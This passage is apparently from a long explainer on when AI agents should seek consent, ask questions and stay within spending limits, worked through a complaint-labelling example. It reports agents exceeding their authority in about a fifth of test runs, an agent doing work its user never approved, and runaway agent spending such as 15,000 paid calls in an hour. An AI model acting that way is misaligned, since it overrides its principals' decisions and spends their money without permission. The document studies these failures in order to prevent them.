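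Even if the agent is right about the complaints, it may misjudge what the manager will approve. The department might plan to hand the work to a contractor in January, or have no money left this quarter. The agent can't weigh reasons it doesn't know about, but asking permission gives the manager a chance to raise them.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents often exceed their authority. They gave four models instructions in ordinary language and ran them on 286 tasks with several settings, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents took an action outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 17.9% when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% in matched tasks where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A test only for harm would have missed more than a third of the violations.

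Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software running it, the reasoning setting and the subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, because an agent already inclined to respect limits may also be more inclined to ask. The simulated user also refused any proposal outside the agent's authority, whereas a hurried manager might approve it.

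An agent can't ask for consent to every choice, and asking about whole categories of action is too coarse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulated day on which an agent takes 18 actions, 7 of them beyond its assigned goals. Some of its spending was necessary and some was overreach, so general permission to spend money would have allowed the overreach, while a ban would have blocked the necessary spending.

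Consent also doesn't tell the agent which opportunities are worth mentioning, so an agent can respect every limit and still miss a useful detour.

Limits on individual payments, like limits on individual steps, don't cap the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, warns that valid payments can add up to more than the user intended. This would happen if the agent paid for the training in three instalments of $80.

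### Consent as the limit

The two views are compatible if consent determines which actions are available and the agent chooses among them by the value of information. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Proactive Service Agents*. Their agent keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only an actual grant or withdrawal of permission can change it.

An action is admissible if the record permits it and

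Pr(loss > H) ≤ ε

where H is the threshold for a severe loss and ε is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The agent then chooses the admissible action with the greatest expected value, counting the chance to wait and act later. If it doesn't know whether it has permission to act, it must not act, but it may ask. The risk condition applies even after the manager says yes. Approval for a $240 training run wouldn't justify one with a serious chance of exposing the customers' data.

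Under this rule, an agent with an $80 limit cannot train without asking, so it has three of the four policies left on Friday. At p = 0.25, the limit does not change the choice because the deferred question was already the cheapest policy. At p = 0.95, training without asking would cost $262.90 on average and asking first costs $273.80, so respecting the limit adds $10.90.

As long as the manager answers in time, asking adds at most $20, the cost of the interruption. The agent can still train the classifier if the manager agrees, and $20 is a small price for sometimes avoiding a $240 charge based on a bad estimate.

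A firm limit costs more, and does real harm, when nobody answers. With the manager away for the weekend, the agent has to label the first batch directly and defer its question, for an expected cost of $308.90 at p = 0.95, which is $46 more than training without asking. If the batch needed the classifier, the manager could come back on Monday to an unfinished job.

Tang and colleagues make authorisation a hard limit, rather than treating lack of consent as another cost, to stop an agent from spending without permission whenever the saving exceeds the penalty. A $100 penalty for unapproved spending would deter the agent in the complaints job, since training without asking saves at most $58 compared with a deferred question. But in a job with every price ten times as high, the possible saving would be $580, and an agent sure that the complaints would recur would accept the penalty and spend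 $2,400 without permission. Tang and colleagues offer their framework as a way to analyse agents and report no test of it.

A hard limit still needs a figure, and the manager never gave one, so the agent has only its own estimate of $60 plus a small margin. It would still have to use its judgement on a borderline charge of $70, but a mistake there would cost the manager little.

The manager can avoid many of these questions by agreeing to a rule in advance. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that someone can authorise a procedure instead of each decision. The manager might let the agent train a classifier whenever it expects the training to pay for itself within six batches and to cost less than $250. An agent that found the calendar entry could then start on Friday night without messaging the manager. The permission wouldn't cover buying a customer database, and it might no longer apply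 after a budget cut in January. The manager's consent would also be weak if the agent had proposed the rule without mentioning that a one-off job would lose $182.

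## Choosing when to ask and what to say

Unless the manager has agreed to a rule in advance, the agent has to ask about the classifier, and the cost of asking depends partly on how it writes the question. The earlier comparison assumed that a question takes 15 minutes of the manager's time, or $20. If the manager can answer in two minutes, the question costs about $2.70, and the expected cost of asking first falls from $131 to about $114. That is less than the $125.50 for asking in the final report, so a clear question can make it worthwhile to ask first.

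### How quickly an answer loses value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how the value of an answer changes during a job. They used 84 task variants from three benchmarks. Each variant lacked at least one important detail about the goal (such as the output format), the input (such as where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or the background context.

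The agent could not ask for the detail. It received it partway through the run, in a message written like a user's afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model typically needed with complete instructions. In comparison runs, the agent either had the detail from the start or never got it. The experiment took 6,048 runs, with three attempts per condition and up to four models.

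The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in jobs of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software, which took up to 121 actions.

| When the agent got the detail | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
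| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. In one task, the user wanted a file for spreadsheet analysis, and the agents produced JSON, which is meant mainly for programs, instead of a CSV table. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

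Answers about inputs lost value more gradually, partly because agents could search for the data themselves. Gulati and colleagues conclude that these answers remain useful until about halfway. But the success rate at that point was 0.36, compared with 0.33 without an answer. With only 28 combinations of task and model, that difference is about one success. The MCP-Atlas figures for answers about goals come from only 18 combinations.

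The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the timing of goal answers made no clear difference, but agents there rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. The steep early drop therefore appeared in only one set of short tasks.

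To explain why timing should matter, the researchers propose an inequality:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the agent's commitment, the fraction of its actions so far that depend on the missing detail. An answer can't fix work that the agent can't undo. Commitment to a wrong goal builds up faster than commitment to a wrong input, because almost everything an agent does depends on the goal and fewer steps depend on any one input. The researchers used the inequality to make predictions and did not measure C(t) directly. The inequality also fits sending an email better than writing a computer program, because the agent can rewrite the program. This may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

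The study did not test preparatory detours, where a wrong guess often wastes money without making the task fail. But the idea of commitment still applies if we measure it in dollars. If the agent labels the complaints directly and they turn out to recur, an answer that was worth $456 at the start is still worth $398 after the agent has labeled the whole batch.

If the agent trains the classifier and the job turns out to be a one-off, the answer loses its value much faster. It is worth $182 at the start and, if the $240 is all machine rent, loses about $27 with each hour of training. After 6 hours and 50 minutes it is worth nothing, because by then finishing the training costs no more than labelling by hand. The agent can ask at almost any point on the direct route, but it should ask about the classifier before it rents the machine.

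An agent can't always ask early. In Yang's simulation example, the useful time to ask was midway through the job, after the tests began to fail unpredictably but before the agent had loosened them.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models could choose whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, with the first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the instructions included a warning that information might be missing and a direction to ask for it.

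The paper concludes that no model asked at the best time. However, it found an early window for goal questions on MCP-Atlas but not on TheAgentCompany. Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, although other differences between the models could explain this. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

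### A short trial before asking

An agent that asks within a minute of getting the job can give only a vague estimate of what the preparation will take. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) observes that Claude runs into more unknowns as it does more work. Doing a little work first can therefore make the question much more precise, and the agent should start with work that both options require.

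The agent could label the first 300 complaints directly, which costs $6 and takes 12 minutes. These labels are part of the finished batch and can also serve as training examples for the classifier. The agent can use them to judge how clearly the 12 categories differ, and so roughly how many examples the classifier will need. Suppose this narrows the estimated cost of training from $150–$450 to $200–$300.

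A trial of the training itself is harder to justify. Running 5% of it might cost $12 and narrow the estimate further, but the agent would be starting the spending it wants to ask about. At a 25% chance of recurrence, the $12 would be wasted three times out of four. The extra precision also probably wouldn't change the decision. At any price between $200 and $300, the classifier needs more than three batches but no more than six to pay for itself, so a better estimate matters only if the manager expects four or five.

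If such a trial is worthwhile, the agent should run it without asking only when the cost fits within the existing budget. The $12 and the $60 of labelling total $72, which is borderline for this manager. The agent should report the $12 but not use it as an argument for continuing, because the money will already have been spent whatever the manager decides.

### Interruptions and habitual approval

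The best time for the agent to ask may be a bad time to interrupt the manager. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found in *If Not Now, When?* that the effects of an interruption depend on when it comes during a person's task. A question sent a few minutes after the request will probably reach the manager while they are still thinking about the complaints, but the same question sent an hour later may interrupt other work.

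The minutes lost also don't measure the full burden of an interruption. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people compensated for interruptions by working faster, but felt more stress. The agent's figure of $2.70 for a two-minute question counts the manager's time but not the annoyance. Both studies long predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of how interruptions affect people than of how often an agent should write to them.

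Frequent questions also get worse answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

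An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The researchers hid a dangerous command among the routine prompts that 1,053 paid testers saw while coding. According to a blog post by Hyrax, only 143, or 13.6%, caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to review commands, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the decline within a session is hard to explain that way.

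Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, and infers that users read plans carefully but approve single prompts by reflex. Attention may not explain the whole gap, since a plan contains more to object to. Still, the figures support asking the manager once about the whole detour. If the agent asks separately for permission to rent a machine, install software, copy the complaints and then start the training, the manager may approve every step without noticing the $240 cost.

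### What the question should contain

The agent should first check whether it needs to ask the manager. *Ask user*, part of the documentation for another agent, OpenClaw, reserves questions for decisions that belong to the user. It excludes routine confirmation and anything the agent can work out from the request or a sensible default. If the complaints file is called "October" and sits in a folder with files for the previous nine months, the agent already has good evidence that the task recurs, but it would still need the manager's approval for the $240.

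Here is a bad version of the question:

> I could handle this more efficiently by fine-tuning a lightweight classifier on a labelled subset before running inference on the full dataset. This may use some more compute. Shall I proceed?

A busy manager will probably say yes, since the message offers efficiency and mentions no price. The agent will then have permission from someone who hasn't seen the price, and it still won't know whether the complaints will recur, which determines whether the training is worthwhile. The manager may also be surprised by the bill.

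A better version says what the choice depends on:

> I can label these 3,000 complaints in two hours for about $60. If you expect more batches like this, I could first train a small program to do the sorting, which would cost $200 to $300 now and about $2 per batch afterwards. I recommend the training only if you expect at least six batches over the next year, including this one. You would save about $400 to $500 with twelve batches, but lose about $140 to $240 if this is the only one. Will there be more batches, and if so, may I spend up to $300 on the training? If I don't hear from you by 9 a.m. on Sunday, I'll label this batch for $60 without the training.

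The message starts with the direct route because the manager asked for that route and can compare the detour with it. The price is a range because the agent's estimate could be wrong. The manager approves the top of the range, so the agent doesn't need to ask again if the training run costs $280.

The message has separate questions about future batches and money because the manager may answer yes to the first and no to the second.

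A recommendation makes the message easier to answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, suggests telling the model to give a recommendation rather than an exhaustive survey of the options. A recommendation can also push a hurried reader towards saying yes, so this one includes the condition it depends on and what would be lost if that condition turned out to be false.

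The same guide notes that after working for a long time, the model may write in shorthand that the user has never seen. It suggests that the model's closing message give the outcome first, then the one or two things it needs from the user, each explained as if it were new. The better version therefore replaces "fine-tune a lightweight classifier" with "a small program to do the sorting," since the manager can decide whether to pay for the training without knowing how it works.

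The last sentence means that the complaints will get sorted even if the manager doesn't reply. The Sunday deadline leaves 24 hours before the batch is due. Training takes nine hours, and labelling by hand takes another two if training fails, so there are 13 hours to spare.

### Working while the question waits

An agent should seldom need to ask a blocking question, which makes it stop and wait for the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests that when a question comes up partway through a job, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It can then usually state an assumption and continue. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it should send its progress so far and end the message with the question.

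On Friday, the agent can remove duplicate complaints, label the first 300 and set up the results table, since both routes need these steps. But labelling the other 2,700 costs $2 per hundred, and the classifier could save nearly all of that. Since the batch isn't due until Monday, the agent gains nothing by hurrying and should wait until Sunday morning for the reply. If the batch were due on Friday night, the agent should keep labelling, because the manager could lose at most $58.

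Whether the agent can reverse a step is a good first test of whether it can go ahead. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes sample instructions that encourage the model to take local, reversible actions, such as editing a file, but to ask before doing anything that is hard to undo or affects shared systems. Under separate instructions for payments, the model prepares a payment request and a person releases it. Developers can remove this rule if they want the agent to pay for things itself. Similarly, the complaints agent can fill in the order for the training machine without submitting it, so that training can start soon after the manager approves.

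Sometimes an agent can do the work first and let the user review it. According to Anthropic's *Week 27* (2026), a summary of that week's changes to Claude Code, background agents that finish a piece of code now submit it as a draft for review instead of stopping to ask. The user can then discard the draft. This doesn't work for the classifier, because the agent has already spent the $240 by the time the manager sees it.

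An agent can ask a question and keep working only if the software running it supports this. Anthropic recommends giving long-running agents a tool for messaging the user without ending their turn, but warns that the model rarely uses it unless its instructions specify when to. Anthropic's developer documentation also describes how an agent with nothing left to do can save its session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives.

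### When nobody answers

Users of Claude Code have complained both that it doesn't ask enough and that it stops to ask too often. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a week in which the agent kept starting work that Milco had never approved. When Milco asked why, the agent produced a paragraph from its system prompt, the product's standing instructions to the model. According to that paragraph, the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions. The instruction that followed was: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The model was to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

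Milco then found the same text in Claude Code's files, although the program apparently includes it only under some settings. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends the same wording to developers but doesn't say whether Claude Code uses it. The guide offers it for complex, unattended jobs, where the model might otherwise stop to ask permission for work the user has already requested. It also warns that the text can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, which is close to what Milco experienced.

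The instruction doesn't clearly cover training the classifier. The agent can delete the classifier afterwards, but that won't recover the $240. One model might treat the training as a reversible step towards sorting complaints, while another might treat it as a change of scope. Anthropic tells developers who need specific confirmations to list them after the opening sentence, and a developer who cares about costs should include a spending amount in that list.

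Milco's own solution was a counter-instruction telling the agent that the user is always watching and that it must ask about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. This would probably have prevented the unwanted work. But coding involves a great many such decisions, and judging by the approval figures, most people would soon stop reading the questions. The claim that the user is always watching would also be false whenever Milco was away.

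Stopping to ask can also annoy users. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says that people really dislike it when Claude Code finishes two of a job's five parts and asks whether to continue.

A second dispute concerned the tool Claude Code uses to show multiple-choice questions. Anthropic had changed it so that the agent went ahead on its own if the user didn't answer within 60 seconds. Thariq Shihipar, who made the change, explained in an online discussion that questions had unexpectedly blocked many users' long-running jobs. Shihipar apologised and said the feature should have been optional and listed in the changelog.

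Sixty seconds is very little time to answer a question that needs thought. One user in the discussion turned to a second screen to look up the answer, and the agent had moved on by the time they turned back. But the critic whose article started the discussion sympathised with the reason for the change. They had sometimes left Claude Code with a job that should have taken hours, then come back to find that it had asked a question early on and done nothing since.

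Anthropic announced in its release notes that its agent would no longer continue automatically by default when a user leaves a question unanswered. *Week 27* dates the change to the week of June 29 to July 3, 2026. Users can still turn on a time limit. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) lists choices including 60 seconds, 5 minutes and 10 minutes, and reports that the agent takes the option already selected when time runs out.

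In both disputes, the software had no information about whether anyone was there to answer. Another user in the Thariq discussion has had good results from providing this information, for example by telling the agent that they are going to make dinner and that it should work alone for two hours. The manager could do the same on Friday by saying when they will next read their messages.

According to another comment in that discussion, the question tool handles authorisation, missing information and preferences, and these shouldn't share one time limit. The same distinction applies to the complaints job. If the agent asks how to order the 12 categories in the report, it can choose an order after a minute, because the manager can easily change it. If it asks whether the complaints will recur, it can assume that they won't, say so in the report and label the batch directly. If it asks to spend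 $300, it should not take silence as a yes, however long it waits. Direct labelling should always be the preselected option, because if training were preselected with a 10-minute limit, the manager could lose $240 by stepping away briefly.

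## Keeping an approved detour within its budget

In this version of the example, the manager doesn't see the agent's question until Monday. By then the agent has labelled the first batch directly for $60, as it had said it would. The manager replies that the complaints will come every month and approves $240 for the classifier, though the agent had asked for up to $300. The agent now has about a month until the next batch, but it still has to notice early if the training is going to cost more than the $240 limit.

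### Spent, committed and remaining money

The agent should keep a running record of the money it has spent and the money it has committed, which means agreed to pay but not yet paid. The next hour of a rented machine is a typical commitment. What it can still use is

remaining = approved − spent − committed

If the agent has spent $80 and booked the machine for another hour at $27, it has $133 left. If it forgot the booking, it would calculate that it had $160 left and might start a $150 job that it couldn't pay for.

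The agent also needs to forecast the final cost by adding the money spent so far to the expected cost of the remaining work. The balance alone can be misleading, because an agent with more than half its money left may have done only a quarter of the job.

Ordinary software should do these sums, because language models do them unreliably while they work. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions and a total of $10,000 to spend on web searches at a fixed price. One version of the prompt included the number of searches the model could still afford. The other included only the total, the price and the number of searches so far, so at $50 a search, a model that had made 150 searches had to work out that it could afford 50 more.

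When the prompt gave the remaining budget, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to exceed the budget. When the models had to calculate what remained, none kept their searches under control. Wu and colleagues call this second version an implicit budget, although the prompt still states the total. A manager who never mentions a limit gives an agent much less information.

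### Alerts, stops and reservations

A spending alert notifies someone when the bill reaches a set level, but the work continues. A stop ends the work once the bill has crossed the limit. A reservation sets money aside before a step begins, as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card at check-in, and the step can't begin if too little is left.

The table shows what each one does if the agent has spent $230 of its $240 and the next step costs $50.

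| Control | What happens | Spent after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at $216 | The manager already has a message, and the step runs | $280 |
| Stop after the limit | The step runs, then the agent stops | $280 |
| Reservation | The step doesn't start | $230 |

A stop can also trigger late. If charges take two hours to appear, a machine that costs $27 an hour will add more than $50 to the bill before the stop takes effect.

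Reservations matter most when several sub-agents share a budget. Suppose $133 remains and two of them are each about to start a $100 job. Both could check the balance, find enough money and begin. When the software reserves $100 for the first job, $33 is left, so it refuses the second. If the first job costs only $85, the software returns the other $15 to the budget.

Automatic spending controls depend on correct billing data. In July 2026, a fault at Amazon Web Services made some customers' estimated bills jump from a few cents to billions of dollars, as Shanklin (2026) reported in *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*. Amazon said the estimates did not reflect actual charges. An automatic stop based on them would have halted work for no reason. An agent that keeps its own record of spending can compare it with the estimated bill and report a large difference.

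An overrun can be very expensive when nobody is watching. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Anthropic's Claude, went 860% over budget and failed. Those figures imply an original budget of a little under $190,000. The job was to match author information to product listings, and TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) reports that the overrun went unnoticed for five months.

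*Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude* (2026), a French account, attributes the story to the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with an internal presentation. It is unclear whether the model was working as an autonomous agent. Still, if someone had read an alert sent at twice the budget, Amazon would have had a chance to save about $1.4 million.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a faster case, in which an alert would have been useless. An agent that corrected discrepancies in a financial company's accounts came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, which cost about $50,000.

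That is roughly $3.33 a call and at least four calls a second. A $240 limit with reservations would have halted the agent after 72 calls, or about 17 seconds. Churchill's account, published on a company blog, is second-hand. It relies on a report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant that does not name the customer.

### Planning around a stated limit

A reservation prevents overspending, but it can leave the principal with an unfinished classifier. Several research groups have therefore tried to make agents plan within their limits.

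The simplest method is to keep showing the agent how much of its budget remains. In the Google-led study *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a Budget Tracker that shows a model, after each action, how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard questions that required web research.

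| Method | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without the tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as an untracked agent with a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. It made the agent use more of a small allowance, which is consistent with the instruction in its message to "make the best use of the available resources". That instruction is poor advice for the classifier, because if the agent can finish the training for $180, the manager would like to keep the other $60.

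Showing a model its spending also doesn't guarantee it will stay within the limit. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools that cost between 5 and 50 units per use. GPT-4.1 mini was shown the prices and its running total, but it overspent on 32.8% of tasks.

Their own method, INTENT, checks each paid call before the agent makes it. INTENT first predicts the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked, then estimates the probability p that each call really will work. An agent tends to repeat a failed call until it succeeds, so the expected cost of a call is its price divided by p. INTENT allows the next call only if the agent can afford it and

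γ × Σ (price ÷ p) ≤ remaining budget

where the sum covers all the calls in the plan and γ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a plan contains one call that costs 10 units and has a 50% chance of working, and another that costs 15 and has a 75% chance. The prices add up to 25, but the expected cost is 20 + 20 = 40. With 45 units left, INTENT allows the first call if γ is 1 and blocks it if γ is 1.2, because 1.2 × 40 = 48. After blocking a call, it shows the agent the predicted plan and the weak points, so that the agent can look for something cheaper.

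| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running total in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Simple search that drops over-budget plans | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Any run that went over budget counted as a failure, so part of the improvement came from enforcing the limit, as the result for the simple search shows. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as an agent with the prices in its prompt, and the 50-unit budget did not cover those tokens. When tools are cheap, this kind of planning could cost more than it saves.

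In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider how an agent should divide a budget among several approaches to a problem. Their Budget-Aware Value Tree keeps a collection of partial solutions. It picks one, and the model proposes a next step, such as a search. The same model then rates how much the step helped and adjusts that partial solution's score. If the score is high enough, the model writes an answer. Otherwise, it continues in the same direction if the step helped and tries a different one if it didn't.

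The remaining budget affects which partial solution the method picks next. A partial solution with score V has a chance of selection proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the fraction of the budget left, taking whichever of tool calls and tokens is closer to running out. With two partial solutions that score 0.8 and 0.4, the method picks the better one 67% of the time when the budget is full. It does so 80% of the time with half the budget left and 94% of the time with a quarter left. The search thus explores widely at first and concentrates on the best prospect as money runs short. If the tool calls run out before there is any answer, the model has to write one from the most promising partial solution.

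The researchers compared this method with a standard approach that makes many separate attempts and takes a majority vote. On four sets of questions that need several searches each, the small model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 33.8% exact answers using the method with at most 5 tool calls, and 33.4% using voting with 20. In a further test with 10 calls, voting got 26.8% and a tree that chose partial solutions at random got 21.5%. Adding the scores raised the tree's result to 30.9%, and adding the budget exponent raised it to 38.8%.

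An agent could train its classifier in a similar way, by trying a few setups on small samples and then spending most of the $240 on the best one. But the manager approved $240 as a maximum and would be happy if the agent spent less, whereas the Budget-Aware Value Tree normally keeps searching until its budget is gone, even after it has found an answer.

In all these studies, the researchers state the budget. A principal often gives no figure, and an agent using these methods would then be enforcing its own guess.

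### Forecasting the final cost

The easiest way to forecast the total cost is to divide the money spent so far by the fraction of the work done. If the agent has spent $110 and a quarter of the training is complete, the forecast is $110 ÷ 0.25 = $440.

This assumes that the rest of the work will cost as much per step as the first part. If $50 of the $110 paid for one-off setup, the first quarter of the training cost only $60. The other three quarters should then cost $180, and the forecast falls to $290. The agent should therefore separate out one-off costs before it extrapolates.

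Costs can also rise as a job goes on, because an agent usually rereads its earlier text at every step. Ouyang and colleagues include this in their forecasts. If one stage of a job adds g tokens to the text and the next stage makes n calls to the model, the next stage processes an extra n × g tokens. A 2,000-token error log followed by 50 calls therefore adds 100,000 tokens. AI companies often charge less for repeated text, but they still charge for it.

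Before a job started, this method's average error was 2.2% larger than the best alternative's. When it forecast the remaining tokens after each completed call, its error was 27.8% smaller. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed past runs under different spending policies, a policy that used the updated forecasts let as many runs finish as a fixed budget did, with 21.3% fewer tokens.

Models are slow to detect on their own that a budget will run out. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models as they worked on puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to every step and asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more of the budget it would need, or to report that it could no longer finish within the budget. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. In runs that eventually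 failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone.

In the warehouse, the researchers also compared the models' estimates with simple extrapolation. The models usually predicted storage space better, but extrapolation often predicted money just as well. An agent should therefore start with extrapolation and use its judgement to account for what it leaves out, such as a set-up cost.

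Late warnings can still be worth acting on. If the agents had stopped as soon as they declared a task impossible, they would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. They would also have abandoned some runs that later succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A false alarm does less harm if the agent asks a question instead of stopping.

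A rising forecast may also mean the agent is stuck. When Bai and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same coding task, the most expensive attempts were no more accurate than moderately priced ones, and in them the agents kept reopening and editing the same files. If the classifier's bill rises from $110 to $150 while training is still only a quarter done, the forecast becomes $600, and the agent should find out what is wrong before it asks for more money.

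### When the forecast exceeds the approval

Suppose there was no large set-up cost, so the forecast of $440 stands. Finishing the classifier will cost another $330, and using it on the 11 remaining batches will cost $22, for a total of $352. Labelling those batches directly would cost $660. Continuing would therefore save $308, but the manager approved only $240, which isn't enough to finish the training.

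The agent should save the partly trained classifier, switch off the machine and ask. While it waits, it shouldn't spend the $130 of approved money it has left, because that money would be wasted if the manager refused to pay the rest.

Like the cost of a short trial, the $110 should not affect the recommendation. Letting money that nobody can recover influence a choice is the sunk-cost error. Each batch costs $58 less with the classifier, so the agent should recommend continuing only if

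cost to finish < $58 × batches left

With 11 batches left, the right-hand side is $638, which is more than $330. If the manager now learned that only five more batches were coming, it would fall to $290, which is less than $330, and the agent should recommend stopping. The $110 already spent would not be a reason to continue.

The error can also make an agent stop too early. With seven batches left, the classifier would save $406. An agent that compared this with the full cost of $440 would stop, even though finishing costs only $330.

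Looking only at future costs has a drawback for the manager, though. Suppose the training will really cost $700. On Monday, nobody would have chosen to pay $722 for the classifier route when direct labelling cost $660. But once the agent has spent $240, finishing costs $460 plus $22, and continuing looks like the better choice. A series of low estimates can therefore lead a manager into a project they would have rejected at the start, even if every decision along the way is sensible. To guard against this, the agent should give the original figure and the new total along with the cost to finish:

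> Training the classifier will cost more than the $240 you approved. It is about a quarter done and has cost $110, so I now expect a total of about $440. Spending another $330 to finish it would still save you about $310 over the 11 batches left, compared with labelling them directly. I have saved the work and switched off the machine. May I spend up to $500 in total? If not, I'll label the next batch directly for $60.

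The agent asks for $500 because its first estimate was too low and the second one may be as well. At $500, the classifier would still save about $250.

The agent shouldn't send a message like this every time it forecasts a small overrun. It will have to ask at $240 anyway if the training isn't finished, so asking at $110 adds an interruption only if the training would have finished within $240. Asking early also saves the other $130 if the manager decides to stop. This is worthwhile when the forecast is $440, because a false alarm is unlikely and the manager may well reconsider. It is less useful when the forecast is $250, because the training might still come in under $240 and few managers would cancel it over $10.

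A workable rule is to update the forecast when the job is 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% done, and to ask again in any of these cases:

- The forecast exceeds the approved amount by more than 20%, or by more than 50% at the first check, when forecasts are least reliable.
- The next step would take spent and committed money past the approved amount.
- Finishing would now cost more than it would save.

The percentages are a matter of judgement, and a manager with a tight budget might want lower ones. The table shows how the rule applies to the $240 approval.

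| Spent | Share done | Forecast | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 10% | $300 | Continues |
| $65 | 25% | $260 | Continues |
| $110 | 25% | $440 | Saves its work and asks |
| $234 | 95% | $246 | Asks before the last step |

The 20% margin affects only when the agent asks about the forecast. It doesn't allow the agent to spend $288, so in the last row the agent has to interrupt the manager over about $6. The manager could have avoided that by approving the $300 in the original request. If the manager now agrees to $500, the agent won't ask about the forecast again unless it rises above $600, which is 20% over the new limit.

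## Training agents to check in

A developer can write many of these rules into an agent's instructions and have software enforce the spending limit. But instructions can't cover every detour, and a spending limit won't make an agent propose a useful detour. The agent has to judge for itself when a question is worth asking, and how well it does so depends largely on its training.

### What a reward for finishing leaves out

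Suppose a developer trains the complaints agent by reinforcement learning. An attempt scores 1 if the sorted complaints arrive by Monday and 0 if they don't. All four of the agent's policies deliver the complaints on time, so they all score 1, even though their expected costs range from $125.50 to $247.50 at a 25% chance of recurrence.

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task:

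advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

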